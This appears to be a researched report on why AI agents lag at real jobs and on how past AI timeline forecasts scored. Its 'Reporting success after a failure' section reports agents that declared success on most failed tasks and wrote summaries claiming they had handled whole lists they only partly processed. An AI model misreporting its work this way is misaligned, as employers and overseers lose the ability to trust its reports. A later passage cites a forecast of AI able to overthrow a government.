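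Epoch AI built a test for this ability around *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. In the part of the game that Epoch uses, a player explores a wilderness and can achieve 21 objectives. This part takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents get the rules and a place to keep notes, and play either 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of their games count, so they can experiment in the rest.

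Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed flat over 30 games, far below an expert's 20 out of 21. The agents kept making the same tactical mistake. Damage uses up the player's cards, and the day ends when the cards run out. A day lasts about 15 rounds for an expert and about five with random play. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lasted fewer than eight. The agents also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, although the choice of deck can double the highest possible score. When Epoch gave them an expert's strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

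After GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that it had achieved a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card, which Epoch has since banned, lets a player avoid much of the planning that makes the game difficult. The best human player had used it too, so this wasn't cheating, but the result is weak evidence about whether an agent can build up a broad skill.

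Another, more informative Epoch measure compares an agent's score after ten games with its score in a separate run of only two, which shows how much the practice added. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that this gain was zero or negative for July's models. An outside audit that month found the agents' notes full of contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes. By October, agents had begun to learn a little from their own notes, with practice adding five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and two or three for other leading models.

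Astra's results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show that agents can also learn quickly within a single session. Deciding what to keep and using it much later seems harder. If better notes are enough, this cause should fade gradually as models improve, and the change between July and October is encouraging. If learning a job requires changing a model's weights while it works, we can't use today's trends to predict when the problem will be solved. The lag could then last for years in work that depends on experience, and end abruptly when someone finds a method.

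### Reporting success after a failure

An agent that doesn't notice its mistake has no reason to correct it. AutomationBench gives agents many chances to make mistakes without noticing. In one task, a company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database lists two other companies with nearly the same name, the spreadsheets contain outdated entries, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email. The agent can easily finish by sending a plausible message to the wrong people.

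Shepard and Salimans counted how often failed runs ended with the agent declaring success. Combining those rates with the models' scores gives the chance that a declared success was real. The last column is an upper limit on that chance because it assumes that agents declared success in every run that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks completed | Failures declared successful | Declared successes that were real |
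|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | At most 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | At most 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | At most 9% |

The agents' reports were almost worthless to an employer, partly because the agents failed so often. The reports would be more trustworthy if the agents completed more tasks, even if they were no better at judging their own work. If a model completed 60% of tasks and still reported 72% of its failures as successes, about 68% of its reported successes would be real.

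An agent that checks its own work poorly also misses chances to retry. Suppose each attempt at a task has an independent 50% chance of success, and the agent can try twice. If it recognizes every failure and tries again, it succeeds 75% of the time. If it misses 72% of its failures, it succeeds only 57% of the time.

Many of the failures came from agents stopping too soon. Some gave up after a few searches, or processed only part of a list of emails and then wrote a summary as if they had handled them all. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) suggests that Grok 4.3 may also have stopped too soon, since it took the fewest turns of the models tested in July and did worse than more persistent ones. Telling a model to check its work isn't a complete fix. When Sinha and colleagues tried this on the running-total task, earlier mistakes still led to new ones. Adding a separate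 critic agent did improve results on the Remote Labor Index.

These figures may exaggerate how badly agents judge their own work. Shepard and Salimans planted misleading records and have no human results for comparison. A clerk who copied an outdated exchange rate would probably report success too. The figures also come from models from the spring, and success rates have since risen several times over.

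If a firm can write a reliable check for a task, it could remove most of this problem within months by having the scaffold run the check before the agent can stop. Without such a check, the agent would need to recognize good work itself, which is the same ability that developers find hard to train.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well at intelligence tests and board games while failing at things a one-year-old does easily, such as seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. A common explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort.

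Training data for acting is also scarce. Models learned to reason largely from text that people had already written, but nobody had kept a comparable record of hand movements or mouse clicks. *Simulation and Human Mocap*, a set of notes on robotics, points out that a real robot can collect at most 24 hours of experience a day, which is why engineers turn to simulation.

For office work, the argument is that agents reason well enough but have trouble using screens designed for people. This is plausible, since agents sometimes fail even to select the text in a document. Physical tasks give the argument more support. Wang and colleagues note that an agent controlling a robot arm may reliably move one colored cube but fail completely when a task needs three such steps, even though web agents can handle tasks of that length.

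But poor vision can't explain all of the agents' failures. In AutomationBench, agents read and change records through text commands instead of a screen, and in April none completed 10% of the tasks. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro just the tools each task required raised its score only from 9.6% to 14.3%. Epoch chose its board game partly because it involves very little spatial reasoning, and July's agents still played it badly.

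Agents are also getting better at using screens. OpenAI reports that Astra scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 47% less time per task. If perception were the main cause, the lag in office work might be mostly gone within a year or two. Firms could shorten it further by letting agents use text commands instead of screens. The lag in work with physical objects would last longer and need its own forecast.

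Researchers can test this explanation by keeping a task the same and changing only the controls. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) did this with several robots, giving language models controls ranging from direct motor commands to higher-level instructions. A model that succeeds only with the higher-level controls can work out what to do but can't yet manage the movements.

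### The case against a separate ability

Perhaps models don't need to develop a separate agentic ability. On this view, an agent is a model answering a series of reasoning questions, and it fails when the text it receives lacks something it needs. Better tools and fuller information would fix this, and existing models might already be good enough.

AutomationBench contains strong evidence for this. To make sure the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans wrote hints that listed the commands to use and gave clues about the details to enter, but not the values themselves. Small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 scored around 80% to 100% with the hints, but Haiku scored only 1.5% without them. Haiku also completed 97% of a set of simple workflows that came with explicit instructions.

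The scaffold can matter as much as the information an agent is given. In Epoch's board game, the scaffold summarizes earlier play when the context gets too long. Summarizing at 250,000 tokens, instead of when the window was nearly full, raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points. That is nearly three objectives, about as much as agents gained from the original strategy guide. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points, so a setting that helps one model can hurt another. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that this kind of engineering often limits the length of task an agent can complete more than the model does.

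The running-total experiment also fits this view. Its designers separate planning from execution and argue that models fail at execution. But letting models reason before each answer fixed the problem, which suggests that the two abilities are closely connected.

The argument's weakness is that whoever writes the hints has already done much of the job. Finding the right record and the rule that applies to it was most of the work in the Meridian task, as it was with the chair invoice. "Missing context" is a useful diagnosis only if the firm can easily supply the context or a better scaffold lets the agent find it alone.

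More information doesn't always help. When agents in SWE-CoWork received every requirement at the start, they passed more tests but completed no more assignments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still drew a cluttered chart. The view therefore explains failures to find facts much better than failures of judgment. If it is right about a particular job, an old model should improve sharply in a new scaffold, and the lag should end within months at each firm that does the engineering.

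### From a cause to a date

Several causes can hold back the same job, and fixing one of them may change very little. If all of them have to go before an agent can do the job, the closing date is the latest of their separate dates:

A = max(A₁, A₂, …)

For the chair invoice, a program can check the ledger and the agent can use text commands, so the forecast date may depend on when someone writes down the company's payment rule. For an editor's work, the date depends on judgment and experience, which have no reliable trend yet. The timelines below are rough inferences from the evidence for each cause.

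| Cause | Test that would reveal it | Implied timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate | Lengthen a task without making its steps harder, and run it repeatedly. Success should fall smoothly, with failures at random points. | Continues on trend, with 99% reliability about two to four years after 50% |
| Training favors checkable work | Compare tasks of equal length that a program can and can't grade. | One field at a time, with no date yet for work that needs human judges |
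| No learning on the job | Compare an agent's hundredth day in a job with its first. | Gradual if notes are enough, otherwise dependent on a new method |
| Agents misjudge their work | Compare agents' verdicts with an independent check, then let them use the check. | Months where a cheap check exists, much longer elsewhere |
| Seeing and operating are hard | Give the same task through a screen and through text commands. | A year or two for office software, longer for physical work |
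| Tools or context are missing | Keep the model and change only the scaffold and the documents. | Months, at each firm that does the work |

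## Scoring earlier forecasts

Each explanation for the lag implies a different date. Checking how accurate earlier forecasts about agents were, and whether they predicted too much or too little progress, can help us choose between them.

A scorer first finds the forecast's exact words and date, because people often leave out the hedges when they retell it. The scorer then chooses a test that would settle the forecast, preferably one that already existed when the forecaster wrote, compares the forecast with the result, and records the direction of the error. A forecast is *too early* if the date it gave for an ability falls before the ability arrived, and *too late* if that date falls after.

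If the forecast is a number, one ratio gives both the size and the direction of the error:

pace = actual change ÷ forecast change

Suppose a score is 20% and a forecaster expects it to reach 60% within a year, but it reaches 50%. The pace is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, or 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, so the forecast was too early. A pace above 1 would mean the forecast was too late.

### Altman's agents in the workforce

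In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI believed the year might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote that this "may" happen, no outcome could prove him wrong. The word "first" also makes the forecast easy to meet, since a few agents at a few firms would be enough. The change in output is left to score, but he gave no measure for it, so the score depends on which measure one picks.

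Altman was too early for most jobs, but for programming one can argue either way. In his favor, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, notes that by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. Revenue doesn't measure output, though, and the same review cites a randomized trial by METR in which open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. His case is much weaker outside software, since the best agent in October 2025 produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

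Another January 2025 post, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines*, was more careful. It described a slow and a fast future and listed what people would see in each. In the slow one, people call 2025 the "Year of the Agent" but results are mostly poor, and pundits are still announcing the year of the agent after 2030. In the fast one, results in 2025 are mixed and agents spread widely in 2026. This is a good method, but "mostly poor" and "mixed" are too similar to distinguish the two futures using results from 2025.

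### How AI 2027's authors graded themselves

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes how AI might develop through 2027. In the scenario's mid-2025, agents are impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. Companies advertise them as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a budget, but few people use them. Coding agents work more like employees and sometimes save hours or days.

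In February 2026 the authors judged nearly all of this correct, which seems right. Their numerical predictions did worse. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, which is 19% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the leading company's did in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

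The 65% is an average over categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the authors preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. A critic at Second Thoughts argued that even 65% was flattering, because uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, was the measure closest to real usefulness and had reached only 17% of its predicted value. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of the authors said the 17% grade was arguably too harsh. They had overestimated uplift at the start, before METR's trial came out, so later progress looked smaller than it was.

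Their forecast for coding time horizons has two scores. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they published, which contained an error. The published curve is the fairer one to score because it is the one readers saw.

In a second review in the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss. They found the scenario's early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, was mostly wrong.

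Several of the scenario's milestones are due at the end of December 2026, including a 1.9-fold uplift and $55 billion in yearly revenue for the leading company. In a typical run of the model, agents could also complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by then. That forecast may never get a clear score, because METR has so few tasks of that length.

### Two sceptics

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. He said such agents "just don't work" because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He expected the fixes to take about ten years, an estimate he described as an intuition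 from about 15 years in the field.

Business Today's *Never felt this behind* (2025) reported that by late December, Andrej Karpathy was writing that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026) reported that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. One agent took 30 minutes to build a video dashboard that he said would have been a weekend project three months earlier.

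In the October interview, Karpathy called coding agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them every day, although The Decoder's headline was that he had called agents useless. He has since changed his mind about using agents for programming, but his ten-year forecast is about an artificial employee, and he still thinks agents need human direction and judgment. That forecast stays open until about 2035, though his low opinion of coding agents was out of date within two months.

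The score for a "year of agents" forecast depends on how "agent" is defined. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard an interview with Andrej Karpathy. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy was using the word differently. The two could agree on every fact about 2025 and still give the forecast opposite scores.

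In *A Bear Case*, posted on LessWrong on March 5, 2025, Ruthenis argued that language models lacked real agency and would become useful tools but not workers. The post makes many claims, few of them with dates, so a scorer has to assess each one separately.

| Claim in March 2025 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat the FrontierMath test by the end of 2025 | Best score about 41% at the end of 2025 | Too early |
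| Training on checkable problems won't carry over to messier ones | Mostly true in 2025, disputed since | About right for 2025 |
| Software agents break down on complex code, and scaling helps little | By February 2026, agents had written a web browser and a compiler, with flaws | Too late |
| Reports of AI making discoveries on its own will prove misleading | Breakthroughs on famous mathematics problems in 2026 | Too late |
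| AI will still be a tool, not a worker, in the 2030s | | Open |

The second verdict relies on *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* (Wiblin, 2026). Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that reasoning models got much better at mathematics and code but still could not book a flight or organize an event. He discusses the mathematics breakthroughs in his follow-up, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*.

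Ruthenis said in advance that the rest of the argument might fail if AI solved mathematics, but didn't define "solved". One reader complained that the evidence Ruthenis would accept was already practically general intelligence, with no intermediate steps to watch for. A forecast without such steps is nearly impossible to score until it is too late for the score to be useful.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

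AI Digest, the group behind the AI Village, ran a survey around the end of 2024 that avoided most of these problems. It asked for numerical predictions of performance on named tests by a fixed date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions with the results. The last column of the table below adds the pace.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Pace |
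|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (desktop chores) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on mathematics, but they expected progress too early on software repair and too late on desktop chores. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect if people overestimated agents and underestimated mathematics. The ratios depend on the starting scores. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24%. Measured from those scores, the pace on software falls to 0.56 and the pace on mathematics barely changes.

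The OSWorld result could also shorten the lag. AI scored 72.6% by the end of 2025, slightly above the human score of 72.4%, so it would have passed humans at most 15 months after o1's announcement, instead of 19 months after it, in April 2026. But the two scores differ by less than one task, and Epoch AI first published the AI score as 66.3% and later raised it, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

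The largest error was in forecasting revenue. The median forecast for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, but even from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion, revenue grew almost fivefold, and many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. The respondents were hardly pessimistic about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030.

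Respondents overestimated public concern, however. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level machines soon were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later.

### A 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra of METR came third in that survey. By her own account she had overestimated nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. On January 14, 2026, she published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by December 31 was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

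The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra started from the long-run trend and added a few hours in case the recent faster growth continued. The size of that adjustment mattered more than anything else in the forecast. About 400 days separate the model's release from the end of 2026, so METR's three doubling times give

- 196 days (the trend since 2019): 4.8 × 2^(400/196) ≈ 20 hours
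- 131 days (since 2023): 4.8 × 2^(400/131) ≈ 40 hours
- 89 days (since 2024): 4.8 × 2^(400/89) ≈ 108 hours

Cotra's median was therefore close to the slowest trend. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Even if horizons had then doubled only every 196 days, they would have reached about 38 hours by the end of the year. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her software forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

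The original forecast was almost certainly too late, but METR's readings above 16 hours were too unreliable to show by how much. Cotra had already noted in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

Her other forecasts for 2026 also tended to put progress later than it came. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169, but it had reached 174 by November. That rise is roughly 1.33 times what she forecast, though Epoch revises the scale from time to time. In mathematics, she gave about an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AFP reported in July that two Chinese companies' systems had earned full marks. But she thought AI probably wouldn't write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch, which is less demanding than the year's breakthroughs.

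She also made forecasts about everyday work. She expected that by the end of 2026 agents would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. Neither task has a standard test, and she planned to rely on well-informed friends' judgment where she couldn't test something directly. Forecasts about ordinary jobs often lack a standard test, so the forecasts that get scored are mostly about software and mathematics.

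### A question with a clear answer

AI Digest's survey for 2026 included a question about ordinary jobs that had a numerical answer, the best score on the Remote Labor Index by December 31, 2026. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026*, a play-money market, uses the same question and rules.

Only scores from the index's own publishers count. A score of exactly 10% falls in the 10–20% range. The agent gets one attempt at each project, and developers may use any scaffold that doesn't give it an unfair advantage over people. If a model was trained on the test projects, its score can be adjusted or thrown out. Lifland has the final say in disputes.

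The rules also limit spending to what people would have cost. Suppose a test has four projects, for which people would charge $50, $100, $300 and $1,000, and an agent completes half of them. The budget covers the two cheapest projects, plus the price of the dearer of those two for each project the agent failed:

$50 + $100 + (2 × $100) = $350

An agent that spent $5,000 to complete the same two projects wouldn't count.

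Two of the question's clauses are looser. If the publishers release a new version of the index, the question switches to that version, whose projects could be harder. Lifland may also include a 2026 model that the publishers test only after the year ends.

Early in 2026, when the best score was still under 5%, the market gave these odds:

| Best score by the end of 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 6% |
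| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40–50% | 11% |
| 50% or more | 22% |

The probabilities add up to 101% because of rounding. The market's median forecast is about 30%, and the best result from July was 15.8%. If that remains the best result, the market expected progress slightly too early, though it gave a one-in-five chance to the range that includes 15.8%. The result may still be beaten, because a score of 20% would take only ten more accepted projects than Fable 5 had, and the publishers hadn't yet reported scores for the models of late 2026.

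### Too early on jobs, too late on code?

The scored forecasts, sorted by subject, give some support to the common impression that forecasters expect agents in ordinary jobs too early and progress in software and mathematics too late.

| | Too early | About right | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Altman on the workforce, the Remote Labor Index market (so far) | *AI 2027* on personal assistants | The 2025 survey on OSWorld |
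| Software and mathematics | *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey on SWE-bench, Ruthenis on FrontierMath | The 2025 survey on RE-Bench and FrontierMath | The 2025 survey on Cybench, Ruthenis on software agents and on discoveries, Karpathy on coding agents, Cotra on the time horizon and on a mathematics paper |

In software and mathematics, six of the nine forecasts that missed were too late. This is only weak evidence that forecasts in these fields tend to be too late, since a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in nine about 25% of the time. In ordinary work, two of the three misses were too early, though one of those two is provisional. The third, on OSWorld, was too late. OSWorld hardly tests a whole job, but excluding it would leave only two cases.

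The misses aren't independent either. The sharp improvement in coding agents around December 2025 counted against forecasts by Karpathy, Cotra and Ruthenis. Dramatic misses are also more likely to end up in a table like this, because people remember them and write about them.

The year explains the errors about as well as the subject does. All three forecasts that were too early on software or mathematics had deadlines in 2025. Of the six that were too late, progress from December 2025 onward overtook all but the one on Cybench. Forecasters may have been correcting for their last mistake. Cotra's benchmark forecasts were too high for 2025, and her main forecasts for 2026 were too low. AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, moved its dates for automated coding later during 2025, then earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because agents had improved faster than it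 expected. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted arrival of general AI moved more than two years later over 2025, according to Wiblin, just before opinion swung back.

A much longer record would help, but perhaps less than expected. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 (48%) as full hits. Even with 69 forecasts, the margin of error on that rate is about 12 percentage points either way. With only a dozen or so related cases, a forecaster has good reason to widen the range around a date in both directions, but little reason to move the date itself.

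## Projecting when the lag will close

Past errors help a forecaster decide how wide a range to give, but choosing the central date requires another method. The usual ones are to extend a trend, ask well-informed people, or list what agents still can't do and estimate when each obstacle will go. Extending the trend on freelance projects suggests that agents will do half the work to a client's standard sometime in 2027. Forecasts for AI that can do nearly everything run from 2027 to 2040, partly because forecasters mean different things by it.

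### Extending the trend on freelance work

A score can't climb in a straight line forever, because it stops at 100%. A common assumption is that progress on a test follows an S-shape, slow near the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. Log odds, which METR also uses for its time horizons, turn that S into a straight line. For an automation rate p,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is −2.20 at 10%, zero at 50% and +2.20 at 90%.

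On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent did 2.5% of the projects acceptably at the end of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 at the start of July 2026, about 8.2 months later. That gives

- October 2025: ln(0.025 / 0.975) = −3.66
- July 2026: ln(0.158 / 0.842) = −1.67
- gain per month: (3.66 − 1.67) / 8.2 ≈ 0.243

At that pace, agents would go from July's score to 50% in 1.67 ÷ 0.243 ≈ 7 months, around February 2027. They would reach 90% about (1.67 + 2.20) ÷ 0.243 ≈ 16 months after July, around November 2027.

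Much of that slope comes from one model. Without Fable 5, the best score in July would have been Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. The gain per month would be 0.15, and the dates would move to about November 2027 for half the projects and January 2029 for 90%. Models beat specialists at science questions in September 2024, when o1 was announced, so the lag before agents do half of these freelance jobs acceptably would be 29 months with Fable 5 included or 38 months without it.

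A 50% score could be close to human parity on this test. If a second freelancer of equal skill did all 240 jobs, judges would presumably prefer the original freelancer's version quite often, though nobody has run that comparison. A client who wants to stop checking the work would still care more about when agents will reach 90%.

### How much the dates depend on the set-up

Two points determine a line exactly, so the fit looks perfect however bad the assumptions are. The table shows what happens when they change.

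| Assumption | Gain in log odds per month | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's score at face value | 0.24 | February 2027 | November 2027 |
| Opus 4.8's score instead | 0.15 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| July's set-up would have doubled October's score to 5% | 0.16 | June 2027 | August 2028 |
| The pace from October to February resumes | 0.14 | July 2027 | November 2028 |
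| A fifth of the projects stay out of reach | | March 2027 | Never |
| The score rises by equal percentage points each month | | April 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The third row matters because the July agents had better software, more time and a second agent as a critic. If those changes alone would have doubled October's score, they account for about a third of the gain in log odds. A critic can only be added once, so a forecaster shouldn't expect its share of the gain to repeat. The doubling is a guess because the publishers haven't rerun an October agent in the July set-up.

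The fourth row uses the score of about 4% from February 2026, before the July set-up existed. The log odds rose by 0.14 a month from October to February and by 0.32 a month from February to July. Either the models began improving more than twice as fast, or the new set-up produced much of the later gain.

Budgets raise a similar problem. The limit per project rose fivefold in about eight months, from $30 for the first agents to $150 for Fable 5. If the trend depended on budgets rising at that rate, the limit would reach $3,750 by November 2027, about six times what clients paid freelancers on average. That cost forecast is too pessimistic, because Fable 5's larger limit mostly reflects its higher price per token. The Center for AI Safety plans to study the effect of spending separately. Until it does, an employer with a fixed budget can expect to wait longer than the first row suggests.

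Chance also affects the projection. October's 2.5% was six projects out of 240, and two more successes that month would have moved the projected 90% date about three months later. Sampling error alone could put the monthly gain anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.35, a range that includes every slope in the table.

The fifth row shows why the 50% date is safer to quote than the 90% date. If agents never learn to do a fifth of the projects, perhaps including music transcription, the curve levels off at 80%. The 50% date then moves by only a month, but agents never reach 90%.

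The projection is easy to update with a new score. If the best score at the end of December were 25%, the average gain since October 2025 would fall to 0.18 a month, and agents would reach 50% around July 2027 and 90% around July 2028.

### Forecasts that go through AI research

The earliest dates come from people who expect AI to take over AI research first. The automated researchers would then fix whatever AI still does badly, including messy office work, in a process known as recursive self-improvement. If that happens, progress on freelance projects in 2026 would be a poor guide to progress afterward.

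Dwarkesh Patel, whose earlier doubts were mainly about continual learning, adopted this view between August and November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

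Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the subject, in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without doing either. He thinks AI research needs that kind of originality even less, because the main question is whether a new recipe trains a better model, and a company can answer it by running an experiment.

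In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". His forecast depends on progress spreading from AI research to everything else. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers built to improve translation and which turned out to work for images and much else.

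One reader, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure, since models will exploit a badly chosen target. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Models did poorly in November when METR asked them to design tests, which gives Wu's objection some support.

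The AI Futures Project has made a similar change to its dates. The first milestone in its forecasts is Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026, the project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the date six months earlier at his estimate of four months per doubling, without any change in the trend.

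In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) noted that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It therefore added two other measures, company revenue and coding uplift. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The update projects it by estimating how long uplift minus one takes to double. If engineers work twice as fast with AI today, uplift minus one is 1, so the next two doublings would make them three and then five times as fast as they would be without AI.

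The larger change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only an even chance of one arriving before 2029.

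The new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. That implies AI sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3, in which case AI's contribution, at the same 80% share, could be between 1.2 and 2.4. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, although they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ran somewhat ahead of events.

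Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would speed up progress that much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years using a fixed supply of computing, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

Some history supports Erdil's view. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. A researcher also told him that some work that took a year of a machine-learning PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but the field had advanced at a roughly constant rate. Problems get harder, and experiments still need chips. This evidence is only suggestive, because the extra people and better tools of the past couldn't replace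 the whole research process.

Wiblin's dates fall between the two. In July 2026 he said he could imagine AI research being fully automated in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028, though he saw a real chance that the transition would last until the mid-2030s. Since January, his estimates had moved about a year earlier. The safety researcher Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. He gives a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

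Several people moved their dates earlier in the same autumn, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic. If that assessment is wrong, both forecasts lose some of their support.

### Adding up what still has to happen

Forecasters can also start from a particular job and ask what keeps an agent from doing it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI did this in February 2026 for the three tasks from his own work that agents had failed. He gave agents a 5–10% chance of succeeding at each task on the first try by the end of 2026. He estimated that the chance would reach 50% in late 2027 for rebuilding an interactive web page, in mid-2028 for moving a finished article onto two websites, and around the start of 2029 for writing an article he would publish.

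The web page was a fairly well-defined software task, so he could use METR's trend for it. For moving the article, he noted that METR's horizons for using a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures but doubled about as fast. He found no trend for writing, which he expected to improve more slowly because it is hard to score and pays less. The US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. Total pay is therefore about nine times higher in software, which makes it a much larger market for AI companies.

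Part of Ho's forecast is already out of date. He expected agents to manage tasks of about one day by December, but METR estimated in May that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of 16 hours or more. His date for the web page may therefore be too late. There is less reason to move his date for the article earlier, because none of the agents that Epoch tested on its staff's work in November met the standard for an employee.

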